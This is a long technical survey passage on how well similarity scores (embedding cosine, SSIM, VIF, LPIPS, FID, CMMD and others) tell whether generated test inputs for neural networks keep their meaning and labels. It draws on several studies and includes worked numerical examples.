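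*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and 2026 alongside older ones in more than 275 languages. Each model had to place a foreign-language sentence closer to its English translation than to an English version with one change of meaning. Of the four types of change, models detected negation most easily. They had more trouble when the edit swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its antonym or a more general term. No model was perfect, and accuracy fell on longer texts even though only one sentence had changed. Larger models were not always more accurate. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large model from 2025, averaged 80.1%, while LaBSE, a much smaller and older one, averaged 87.9%.

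Ranking a faithful rewording above a reversal does not by itself give a usable threshold. When Frias compared rewordings and reversals that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoders gave the rewording the higher cosine in 79% to 90% of comparisons, so these encoders do represent the reversal. But people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and reword it by changing nearly every word. In 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, the reversal had the higher cosine in every such pair.

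Frias also tested a working system that was supposed to reject rewritten instructions if their meaning had changed. Its threshold was a cosine of 0.60, and it accepted all 56 rewrites with a changed meaning. Their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, while those of 15 faithful rewrites ranged from 0.869 to 0.993. Because the ranges overlap so much, raising the threshold could not separate the two groups. Even thresholds tuned separately to the two sets of rewrites achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on changed and faithful rewrites) of only 57% and 55%. The sets are small and one person labelled them, so the exact rates are uncertain.

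Counting shared words as well seemed to help at first. Frias used other examples to fit a rule that combined this count with the cosine, then applied the rule unchanged to the two sets of rewrites. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on the first set but only 53% on the second, which came from a separate writing session.

Further training can lower the cosine between a sentence and its negation, but it can also make the encoder worse at other tasks. Truong and colleagues trained an encoder on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the average score on four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2. The average over 56 general tasks fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but the score for finding relevant documents fell more, from 43.1 to 35.8.

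## Thirteen image-comparison scores against human labels

For texts, Frias found that adding a count of shared words to the cosine did not produce a rule that worked on new examples. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) tried a larger combination on images in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. They computed thirteen scores for each pair of original and altered images and compared them with human judgements of whether the altered image was valid. The cosine similarity between the images' features had a correlation with those judgements of 0.78 on one collection and 0.01 on the other.

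The thirteen scores include SSIM and VIF, which testers also use individually. LPIPS is not among the thirteen, but one of them works in much the same way. Researchers developed SSIM, VIF and LPIPS to predict human judgements, but not judgements about labels.

### What SSIM, VIF and LPIPS measure

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM as a better measure of image quality than average pixel error. It compares two images one small window at a time. If the two versions of a window have mean brightnesses μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and covariance σ₁₂, then

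SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The means measure brightness, the standard deviations measure contrast, and the covariance shows whether light and dark areas fall in the same places. For example, if an alteration halves a window's contrast, from a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.1, and changes nothing else, the covariance is 0.02 and SSIM is about 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

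Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each producing the same average squared pixel error. SSIM was 0.99 after a shift in brightness, 0.92 after an increase in contrast, 0.77 after speckling, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy compression. SSIM matches how good the pictures look much more closely than pixel error does. However, the boat is recognisable in all five, and the threshold of 0.95 used by Merabishvili and colleagues would accept only the picture with shifted brightness.

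Averaging over windows can also hide a small change that matters. If removing a crack from a photograph of an insulator affects only 1% of the windows, the average SSIM can't fall much below 0.99.

VIF measures how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered image. Sheikh and Bovik, in *Image Information and Visual Quality* (2006), split an image into components of different scale and orientation. They treat any alteration as a weakening of these components, as in blurring, plus random noise. They also add some noise to both images to represent the limits of human vision. For one component with signal variance S and noise variance N, the information in bits is

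½ log₂(1 + S/N)

Suppose S is 15 and the visual noise is 1, so the original carries 2 bits. Blurring that reduces S to 3 leaves 1 bit. Adding noise with a variance of 4 also leaves 1 bit, because S/N becomes 15/5 = 3. VIF is 1/2 in both cases. Increasing the contrast can raise VIF above 1, because it makes details easier to see. The calculation gives no special weight to the details that determine the label.

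Wang and colleagues tested SSIM against people's quality ratings of 344 compressed images, and Sheikh and Bovik tested VIF against quality ratings of 779 images. A rater can give a badly blurred image of a boat a low quality rating and still recognize the boat.

Richard Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced LPIPS in 2018. It passes both images through an image-recognition network and, at several layers, takes the vector the network computes for each position in the image. It scales each vector to length 1, subtracts one image's vector from the other's, multiplies each entry of the difference by a weight and sums the squares. It then averages these sums over positions and adds the averages from each layer to get the distance, which is 0 for identical images.

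The weights in LPIPS come from human judgments of which of two distortions looks smaller. People saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and picked the version that looked closer to the original. They didn't have to say what the patch showed, and a small patch often doesn't contain a whole object.

### A VIF threshold from human recognition

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, did connect VIF to labels. Their principle was that a network's answer should not change if an alteration doesn't affect a person's answer. They needed to know how strong an alteration can be before people start to make mistakes, and measured its strength as

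visual change = 1 − VIF

They set the visual change to 0 if VIF was above 1 or if a second metric indicated that people could not see the difference.

About 2,000 people took part through Mechanical Turk. They saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and labelled it "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each type of alteration, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

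| Alteration | Largest tolerated visual change, ImageNet | Largest tolerated visual change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | – |

A visual change of 0.7 is therefore acceptable for a compressed ImageNet photograph but too large for a compressed CIFAR-10 picture or an ImageNet photograph with colour jitter. No single VIF threshold suits all these cases. Hu and colleagues say the thresholds apply only to images like the ones they tested. They repeated the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the ImageNet images, and got similar results. This is some evidence that the thresholds hold for new images from the same source. However, each subset was part of the full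 set, so the results were bound to agree to some extent.

This is a much better basis for a threshold than a convenient round number, but it doesn't bound the share of accepted images that lost their label. People's average accuracy can stay about the same while a few images become unreadable. The two answers are also so broad that if an alteration made a cat look like a ship, the correct answer would still be "not car". Blur, noise and frost are unlikely to do this, but a generative model could.

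A few unreadable images can matter when the network under test is very accurate. Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers within the tolerated ranges, and none met their requirements with 95% confidence. But on ImageNet, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point or less. The human experiment was too small to detect a drop of that size, so some or all of it might come from images that people could no longer recognise.

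### Power-grid photographs and pictures of cars

Ghobari and colleagues worked with SmartInside AI, a company that uses neural networks to find defects in power equipment. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know whether its networks would work in Canadian weather. It used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures from written instructions, to make nine versions of each of 847 photographs, one for each combination of light, moderate or heavy intensity with rain, fog or snow. The researchers removed images on which two human labellers disagreed, which left 6,493 pairs of original and edited photographs.

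Their other collection came from Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. It contains 1,574 image pairs, in which the altered image has different brightness or contrast, added frost, or JPEG compression.

The table gives the correlation between each score and the human verdict of valid or invalid. A correlation near 1 or −1 means the score follows the verdict closely, and one near 0 means it doesn't. Scores that measure a difference should have negative correlations.

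| Score | What it compares | Power grid | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Features from a trained network | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| VIF | Surviving visual information | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Classifier perceptual loss | Features from a trained network | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Pixel error, relative to the largest pixel value | 0.47 | 0.03 |
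| Texture similarity index | Texture statistics | −0.42 | −0.03 |
| Semantic segmentation score | Outlines of objects found by a network | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| Wasserstein score | Effort needed to turn one set of pixel values into the other | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| Mean squared error | Pixel values | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Histogram intersection | Counts of pixel values | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Histogram correlation | Counts of pixel values | 0.16 | −0.17 |
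| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Distributions of pixel values | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | Altered image and its reconstruction | 0.02 | −0.09 |

Cosine similarity has the strongest correlation on the power-grid photographs and one of the weakest on CIFAR-10. Classifier perceptual loss, the score in the table most similar to LPIPS, is the best on CIFAR-10, but its correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the verdicts. Histogram correlation is positively correlated with the verdicts in one collection and negatively in the other. The reconstruction error, which earlier validators used alone, is almost useless on both, though Ghobari and colleagues think an autoencoder designed for each collection might do better.

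Even a correlation of 0.78 is too low to certify images. If the cosines of valid and invalid pairs followed bell curves of equal width, this correlation would put the two averages about 2.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would accept 11% of the invalid pairs and reject 11% of the valid ones. To accept only 1% of the invalid pairs, a tester would have to reject 43% of the valid ones. On CIFAR-10, a tester using the best score would have to reject about 94% of the valid pairs to meet the same 1% limit.

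### What people meant by "valid"

For the power-grid photographs, "valid" covered image quality and realism as well as content. An image was invalid if it had lost an important part of the equipment, was very blurred or distorted, had extreme colours or unnatural lighting, or contained objects that made no sense. Experts from the company then checked every image that had passed and rejected any that had gained or lost a defect, such as a cracked insulator.

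On CIFAR-10, Ghobari and colleagues counted a pair as valid if most people gave both images the same answer, "car" or "not car". By this rule, a car in unnatural light is valid as long as most people still recognise it. But a photograph of a pylon in the same light could be invalid under the company's rules, even if it preserved every part and defect.

SSIM and VIF are designed to detect poor image quality, so they should agree better with human labels that take quality into account. Cosine similarity may also have matched the labels largely because it tracks quality. On the power-grid photographs, its correlation with VIF was above 0.9, although VIF doesn't recognise objects. This suggests that cosine similarity mostly measured how badly the weather effects had degraded the picture.

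The company most needs to know whether a defect is still visible. Ghobari and colleagues report one combined verdict, so the 0.78 doesn't show how well the cosine detects a missing crack. A crack is a small detail, and a single cosine for the whole image could easily miss it.

The CIFAR-10 verdicts also contain errors from guessing. Half of the original pictures showed cars, so if people can't tell what the altered pictures show, their answers will match the original labels about half the time. If all of the roughly 304 invalid pairs were unreadable pictures, about 304 more unreadable pictures would be among the 1,270 valid pairs by luck. The true number is probably lower, but any such pairs would weaken the correlation between the verdicts and even a perfect measure of readability.

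### Other explanations for the gap

Ghobari and colleagues attribute the higher correlations to resolution. The power-grid photographs measure 512 × 320 pixels, which is 160 times as many pixels as in the 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 pictures. Resolution could well matter, since a tiny picture gives SSIM and VIF little detail to compare, and networks trained on larger photographs may produce poor features for it. But Ghobari and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Shrinking the power-grid photographs to 32 × 32, keeping their verdicts and recomputing the scores would test it. So would computing the scores for Hu and colleagues' ImageNet pairs, which have the same "car" and "not car" labels at a higher resolution.

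The type of alteration probably also contributes. The diffusion model could remove equipment or fill the scene with giant snowflakes, and many scores easily detect such failures. The CIFAR-10 collection mixes four alterations for which people tolerate different amounts of visual change. People's accuracy also hardly falls until the visual change is quite large. Below that point, differences in VIF are only weakly related to the label, which lowers the correlation even if a threshold would work reasonably well.

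The share of valid pairs also differs, at 54.2% for the power grid and 80.7% for CIFAR-10, but this effect is too small to explain the gap. Let d be the distance between the average scores of valid and invalid pairs, in standard deviations within each group, and let p be the share of valid pairs. The correlation is then

r = d√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + d²p(1 − p))

With p = 0.542 and r = 0.78, d is about 2.5. If the cosine had separated the CIFAR-10 pairs equally well, its correlation at p = 0.807 would have been about 0.70.

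The two collections differed in resolution, type of alteration and the meaning of "valid", so comparing them can't isolate how much each difference contributed. The comparison does show that a tester can't treat a correlation from one collection as evidence about another.

### A classifier with human help

Ghobari and colleagues combined the thirteen scores in a program called HiL-TV. Its input is a set of image pairs, some of which people have already labelled as valid or invalid. It then works as follows:

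1. Train a small classifier to predict the verdict from the thirteen scores.
2. Apply it to the unlabelled pairs, and accept every prediction whose confidence reaches a set level, such as 80%.
3. Pick some of the remaining pairs at random and ask a person to label them.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels so far, including its own accepted predictions, and repeat until every pair has a label.

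They ran 720 configurations on each collection and simulated the human reviewer by looking up the stored verdicts. The next table shows the least human labelling that achieved 96% and 99% accuracy. Its last column is calculated from the others.

| Collection | Overall accuracy | Pairs labelled by people | Errors among the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% | 5.0% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43.0% | 1.8% |
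| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 5.6% |

The overall accuracy includes the pairs that people labelled, which are correct by definition. On CIFAR-10, a tester who had people label a random 48.8% of the pairs and accepted the rest would reach about 90%. Using the thirteen scores raises this to 96%, a modest gain for a method that still needs people to label almost half the pairs. When people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, HiL-TV reached at most 90.8%.

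These figures are probably optimistic. Ghobari and colleagues chose the best configurations by checking all 720 against the complete set of verdicts, which a tester wouldn't have, and real reviewers also make mistakes.

Combining the scores still helps. Even without the repeated requests for human labels, the classifier was on average 4.6% more accurate than a VIF threshold and 15% more accurate than a threshold on reconstruction error, given the same number of labels. The repeated requests improved accuracy by another 7.5%, so choosing which pairs people label helped more than replacing VIF with thirteen scores.

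Human review corrects errors only where the classifier is unsure. If an image no longer matches its label but all thirteen scores look normal, the classifier may accept it with high confidence, and no person will see it. The program then adds this wrong verdict to its training data, which could make similar mistakes more likely.

In the comparison with the two thresholds, the complete method's precision averaged 96.7%, so on average 3.3% of the pairs it accepted were invalid. It accepted 99.5% of the valid pairs. If these averages applied to each collection, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of invalid pairs that the method accepts, would be about 4% on the power grid and 14% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 rate would be higher because a smaller share of its pairs are invalid, so the same precision means accepting a larger fraction of them.

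### How testers use the scores

In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019), Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used LPIPS to measure realism. They altered 3D models of objects such as airplanes and buses, mainly by rotating them, until a classifier made mistakes. For their most effective method, the average LPIPS distance from the original image ranged from 0.27 to 0.60 across classes. They concluded that the images were realistic, but gave no reference value for judging whether 0.60 is high or low.

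Merabishvili and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how varied their generated images were. Different CIFAR-10 images that people had judged valid were on average 0.34 to 0.42 apart. By that standard, 0.60 is a long way from the original. The comparison is rough because the image collections differ, but one study used this range of distances as evidence of realism and the other used it as evidence of variety.

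A survey gives better evidence about the 2019 images. Thirty people each looked at 15 altered images and named the object correctly 98% of the time. Their median rating for realism was 6.67 out of 10. The labels stayed correct because turning a 3D model of a bus doesn't make it another object. LPIPS compares images position by position, so its score can be large when an object has only turned. If all 30 people saw the same 15 images, however, the survey covers only those 15.

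In 2026, Weissl and colleagues reported image scores alongside human ratings for their generator, HyNeA. The scores below are averages for ImageNet classes, shown as a range where they differed between the three classifiers under test. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares images at several resolutions.

| Generator | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | Human rating of realism (0 to 1) | Labels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
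| HyNeA | 0.74–0.78 | 0.28–0.35 | 0.75 | 79% |
| Diffusion search of Maryam and colleagues | 0.35–0.57 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.44 | 46% |
| Mimicry | 0.19–0.21 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 29% |

LPIPS, like MS-SSIM, ranks the generators in the same order as people do. This supports using both scores for a rough comparison of generators, although two unrelated rankings of three items would match one time in six. The matching order doesn't provide a threshold for single images, and a lower LPIPS doesn't guarantee more preserved labels. HyNeA's average LPIPS was near the bottom of the range in the 2019 study, but only 79% of its images kept their labels, compared with 98% correct answers in the older survey, although the studies asked different questions about different images.

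HyNeA's images were closest to their originals on CelebA, a collection of faces, with an MS-SSIM of 0.90 and an LPIPS of 0.24. The network under test had to recognise attributes such as glasses or a smile. Removing a smile changes only a small part of a face, so similarity should be high even if the correct answer has changed. Weissl and colleagues write that HyNeA can make an attribute appear or disappear. If the smile has gone, a network that no longer detects it is correct, but the study would still count its answer as a failure. They collected human labels only for ImageNet, so the number of such cases is unknown.

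Merabishvili and colleagues were more cautious and used their SSIM and pixel-distance limits only to screen images before people checked them, because they did not think automatic scores could guarantee validity. Hu and colleagues' results suggest the limits should also have differed between the three collections.

### How many accepted images to check

A tester can measure how well any of these methods works by drawing a random sample of the images it accepts and having people label them. Suppose 1% of the accepted images are bad. The chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. For this chance to be below 5%, n must satisfy

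n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If people check 299 randomly chosen accepted images and find no bad ones, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the accepted images are bad. A limit of 5% needs 59 images with no bad ones, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. If the tester plans to allow one bad image, the 1% limit needs 473 images.

This bounds the share of accepted images that are bad, which determines how far a tester can trust a failure count. To bound the false acceptance rate, the tester would instead need 299 randomly chosen images that people had found bad, and the validator would have to reject them all.

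Checking 299 images is feasible, since HiL-TV needed about 1,270 human labels to reach 96% accuracy on the power-grid photographs. But HiL-TV would be unlikely to pass the check. At its average precision of 96.7%, the chance of drawing 299 accepted images without an error is about 1 in 23,000.

The same calculation shows how little a small human check can establish. In four of Merabishvili and colleagues' Fashion MNIST settings, people judged all 25 images valid. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 11% of such images are bad. DILLEMA's one error in 300 randomly chosen edits gives a limit of about 1.6%.

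To support a failure count, the sample must come from accepted images that the network misclassified, because changed labels are more common among them. The tester also has to set the threshold before drawing the sample. If the tester tightens the threshold because the sample contains errors, or switches to a new generator, they have to draw a new sample.

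## Fréchet Inception Distance: a score for sets used as evidence about inputs

Testers can estimate what share of a set of generated images is bad by having people label a random sample. FID also describes the whole set, and it needs no human labels. But its calculation doesn't use which seed each image came from, so it can't show whether a particular image kept its seed's meaning.

### A perfect score with every label wrong

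Suppose a tester uses 10,000 images of handwritten digits as seeds, 1,000 of each digit. A faulty generator replaces each 0 with a 1 from the same set, each 1 with a 2, and so on, and each 9 with a 0, using every image once. The generated set contains the same 10,000 images as the seed set, so the two sets' embeddings have identical means and covariances. The FID is therefore 0, the best possible score, even though no generated image shows the same digit as its seed.

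If a network classifies 99% of these digits correctly, the tester would count all 9,900 correct answers as failures.

FID can also be poor when every label is intact. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) saved real photographs of faces as JPEG files at a common quality setting (75 out of 100). The compressed photographs looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was about 21. Faces generated by StyleGAN2, a strong image generator, had an FID of only about 3.

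### Why a few bad images hardly change the score

Looking at a few images easily exposes a generator that makes every label wrong. A generator that makes only some labels wrong is harder to notice, and FID is also weak at detecting it.

Suppose each embedding has only one number, and the real images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A generator reproduces this distribution, except that 5% of its images turn into another digit, which moves their embeddings by 2. The mean becomes 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The variance becomes 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 2² = 1.19, so the standard deviation is about 1.091. The score is

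FID = 0.1² + (1.091 − 1)² ≈ 0.018

Moving every image by 2 would give an FID of 4, so spoiling 5% of the images produces less than 0.5% of that score. If only 1% of the images move, the FID is about 0.0008. The score falls this fast because FID averages over all the images before squaring the differences. A harmless change that moved every image by 0.135, such as a slight brightening, would give about 0.018, the same score as spoiling 5% of the images.

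A small share of bad images can still make a failure count unreliable. In the earlier example of a search that selects misclassified digits, 5% of the variants had changed their label, but they made up more than 80% of the failures.

### Computing FID for each class

A tester can also compute a separate FID for each intended label. If the embedding distinguishes 5s from 6s, this should expose the generator that replaced every digit, because the images it meant to be 5s are all 6s and should score badly against real 5s.

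It doesn't solve the problem of averaging. If 5% of the images meant to be 5s have become 6s, they are mixed with the other 95% before the comparison, so the calculation above applies within the class. The score still reacts to harmless changes too: a set of 5s on grey backgrounds could score badly against real 5s on black, even though people would read every one correctly.

Splitting the images also leaves fewer for each calculation. Inception's embedding has 2,048 numbers, but a group of 1,000 images can vary in at most 999 independent directions. The estimated covariance would show no variation in the other 1,049 directions.

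### Dependence on the number of images

Small samples raise FID even when both sets come from the same distribution. In the one-number example, two such random samples of 100 images have an average FID of about 0.03, which is more than the 0.018 caused by spoiling 5% of the images.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the error also depends on the generator. For N generated images, the expected score is approximately

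FID(N) = FID(∞) + K/N

FID(∞) is the score for an unlimited number of images, and K differs between generators. Suppose one generator has FID(∞) = 10 and K = 20,000, and another has FID(∞) = 11 and K = 5,000. With 5,000 images each, they score 14 and 12, so the second looks better. With 50,000 images each, they score 10.4 and 11.1, so the first looks better. Using the same number of images for both generators therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chong and Forsyth observed such a reversal between two generators that they had trained separately with the same architecture.

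Their remedy is to compute FID at 15 sample sizes, fit a straight line against 1/N, and read off the value where 1/N is zero. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found that this reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Testers often have far fewer images than these methods need. For example, Riccio and Tonella collected 100 digits from each generator, far too few for a reliable FID.

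In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators on ImageNet and measured how much FID changed between runs. Retraining with a different random seed changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same trained generator. They recommend reporting results from several training runs and treating FID differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive.

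### Dependence on resizing and file format

Inception takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so a program must resize all others first. Some image libraries average neighbouring pixels when they shrink a picture, while others skip many pixels, which leaves jagged edges. Parmar and colleagues shrank the same real photographs of faces with two common libraries, and the FID between the two results was 4.4. When they resized generated and real faces properly, the FID between StyleGAN2's faces and the real ones was 3.0.

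Compression can even improve the score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches saved as JPEG files. When they compressed the generated images as well, FID improved from 4.00 to 3.48, because the generator had not fully learned to reproduce the compression artifacts in the real photographs. A tester who compares PNG outputs with JPEG seeds is therefore partly measuring a difference in file format.

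### Dependence on ImageNet's categories

Inception learned its embedding by classifying photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, examined how this affects scores for images of human faces, which have no ImageNet category. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more, and traced which parts of the added image affected FID most. These parts were typically outside the face, and they matched the ImageNet category to which Inception assigned the highest probability, such as "seat belt" or "bow tie".

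Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tried to lower FID without improving the images. They generated 250,000 faces, weighted them to minimize the set's FID, and drew 50,000 of them using the weights as probabilities. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a major improvement, but the selected faces weren't clearly better. When they computed the same distance with CLIP's image embeddings, it fell by only 4.3%.

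ImageNet has no category for handwritten digits, so a low FID on MNIST may be weak evidence about the strokes that distinguish a 5 from a 3.

### The assumption of normal distributions

FID compares only means and covariances, which describe a distribution completely if it is normal. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) object that Inception's embeddings are not normally distributed, so two sets can differ in ways that FID misses.

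For example, suppose half of the real images are 3s with an embedding of −1, and half are 5s with an embedding of 1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1. A test generator puts three quarters of its images at 0, halfway between the digits, an eighth at −2 and an eighth at 2. The mean and variance are the same as before, so the FID is 0, although most of the generated images may be unreadable mixtures of a 3 and a 5.

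Jayasumana and colleagues propose a different score, CMMD, which uses CLIP's image embeddings and a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This distance relies on a function k that is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. For real embeddings x and generated embeddings y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two terms measure how similar images are within each set, and the last measures how similar they are across the sets. With k = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the example with the mixed digits gives 0.57 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.53, or about 0.15, so the MMD detects the difference.

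It is unclear how often this advantage matters in practice. Stein and colleagues compared FID with Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an older score that applies the MMD to Inception's embeddings. The two scores ranked generators almost identically when they used the same embedding, and the choice of embedding affected the rankings much more than the choice of score.

CMMD also fails on the generator that replaced every digit with the next one. The two sets contain the same images, so all three averages are equal and the distance is 0, as it would be for any distance that compares only the sets.

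### FID and human judgements of realism

Stein and colleagues ran a large human study to find out whether FID at least measures realism. It covered 41 generators, each trained on one of four image collections: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms and faces. The 1,036 participants, at least 25 per generator, made more than 207,000 judgements. After 40 practice images, each person saw 100 images from one generator and 100 real images from its collection, one at a time, and judged whether each was real. A generator's score was the share of judgements that were wrong, which would be 50% if people could only guess.

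FID correlated strongly with this error rate on only one collection, CIFAR-10. The table lists the results for bedrooms from the best FID to the worst, along with the same distance computed with DINOv2's embeddings. Lower is better for both.

| Generator | FID | Distance with DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | 1.79 | 548 | 14.8% |
| ADM (diffusion) | 2.20 | 60 | 38.7% |
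| Projected GAN | 2.23 | 636 | 14.2% |
| StyleGAN | 2.65 | 240 | 21.7% |
| Unleashing Transformers | 3.58 | 440 | 20.9% |
| iDDPM (diffusion) | 4.54 | 166 | 29.7% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 5.18 | 230 | 26.7% |
| Consistency model | 8.27 | 429 | 15.5% |

The generator with the best FID was one of the least convincing to people. Across these eight generators, the rank correlation between a good FID and a high human error rate is −0.17. It rises to 0.98 when the same formula is applied to DINOv2 embeddings, so the improvement comes entirely from changing the embedding.

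FID also rewards variety, so a generator could in principle get a good score with varied but less realistic images. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately on ImageNet and found that it did not explain the disagreement. But variety does affect the DINOv2 distance. A diffusion model with a setting that makes its images more typical of their class misled people more often than the standard version (33.0% against 28.6%). Its distance was still worse (99 against 79) because the images were less varied.

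This is good evidence that testers should use DINOv2 instead of Inception to compare the realism of photographs. It is not evidence about labels, because nobody in the study had to say what an image showed, and a convincing 6 made from a 5 would count in the generator's favour.

### Translated images from driving simulators

Testers of driving systems often use simulators, but simulated scenes look artificial. Image translation models can make them look more like photographs, though they may also blur or remove objects. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested whether image scores predict how driving systems behave on the translated scenes.

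The researchers studied two tasks. In one, YOLOv3, an object detector, detected vehicles in 1,064 street scenes. In the other, DAVE-2, a neural network, computed the steering angle for a small model car from 197 images of an indoor track. Every simulated scene had a real counterpart. For each task, the researchers trained two translation models, pix2pix and CycleGAN, and kept three versions of each from different stages of training.

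They measured three kinds of error in the driving systems, relative to the results on real images. Prediction error covers wrong steering angles and missed or misplaced vehicles. Confidence error reflects how uncertain the network's predictions are. Attention error shows how far the image regions that influenced the network differ from the vehicles or the road.

The next table gives the correlations for three scores that describe whole sets. Inception Score, the oldest of them, doesn't use real images. It is higher when the Inception network classifies the generated images confidently and the images cover many categories.

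| Task and error | Inception Score | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, prediction | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Vehicles, confidence | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Vehicles, attention | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Steering, prediction | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Steering, confidence | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Steering, attention | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

FID correlated fairly well with the steering network's behaviour but poorly with vehicle detection. KID was more consistent across the two tasks. These correlations are uncertain, however, because each task had only six translation models. If each model supplies one data point, as the description implies, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only two of the eighteen do. Lambertenghi and Stocco also report some smaller correlations as significant, including the 0.41 between Inception Score and prediction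 error, but six points are too few for correlations of that size to be significant.

Scores for single images did worse. A higher SSIM should go with a lower prediction error, and it did in the steering task, but only weakly (correlations of −0.03 to −0.39). For vehicles in pix2pix images, a higher SSIM went with a higher error (0.18 to 0.26). The correlation between prediction error and cosine similarity, computed with a general image-recognition network, ranged from −0.21 to 0.18 across both tasks.

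The most consistent score compared only the parts of the image that mattered to the task. Lambertenghi and Stocco trained a network to label every pixel of a scene, then compared the original and translated images on the vehicle pixels for one task and the road pixels for the other, steering. The difference correlated with prediction error in the expected direction for all twelve translation models, at 0.15 to 0.57 for the vehicle task and 0.31 to 0.44 for steering. A version that compared all the pixel labels did much worse, with correlations from −0.09 to 0.26. This supports checking the content that determines the answer instead of the whole picture. However, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in error, and the score's correlation with attention error was mostly in the wrong direction.

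The study also didn't measure whether people would give the translated images the same labels. Prediction error rises if the translation erases a car or if the detector misses a car that is still clearly visible. Only the second case is a genuine failure of the detector. A tester who discarded images using a score that followed prediction error perfectly would discard both kinds of image.

### Using FID to compare generators

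FID is more useful for comparing generators, which is what it was designed to do. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that a very high FID reliably indicates failed training, and that FID is dependable for tracking progress within a single training run. Small changes to a generator that lower its FID also usually make its images look better. Problems arise mainly in comparisons between generators with different designs or training methods.

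This is useful to testers because many test input generators depend on a generative model. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) describes one of them, CIT4DNN (Dola, McDaniel, Dwyer and Soffa, 2024), as systematically covering combinations of values in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. A tester could reasonably use FID to choose between two versions of that autoencoder if the real images, sample size, resizing code and file format are the same for both. Weissl and colleagues go beyond this by using FID to compare the realism of finished test inputs from generators with different designs, which is the kind of comparison Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warn about.

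FID is less suitable for judging CIT4DNN's final tests, because CIT4DNN deliberately looks for rare inputs. In the one-number example, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a test set made only of real images whose embedding is more than 2 away from the mean has a standard deviation of about 2.40. Its FID is therefore (2.40 − 1)², or about 1.95. That is roughly 100 times the score of the set in which 5% of the images had changed their label, although every rare image is real and correctly labelled. A tester who adds fog or darkness because the original collection has too little of either should also expect a higher FID.

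### Newer scores and single images

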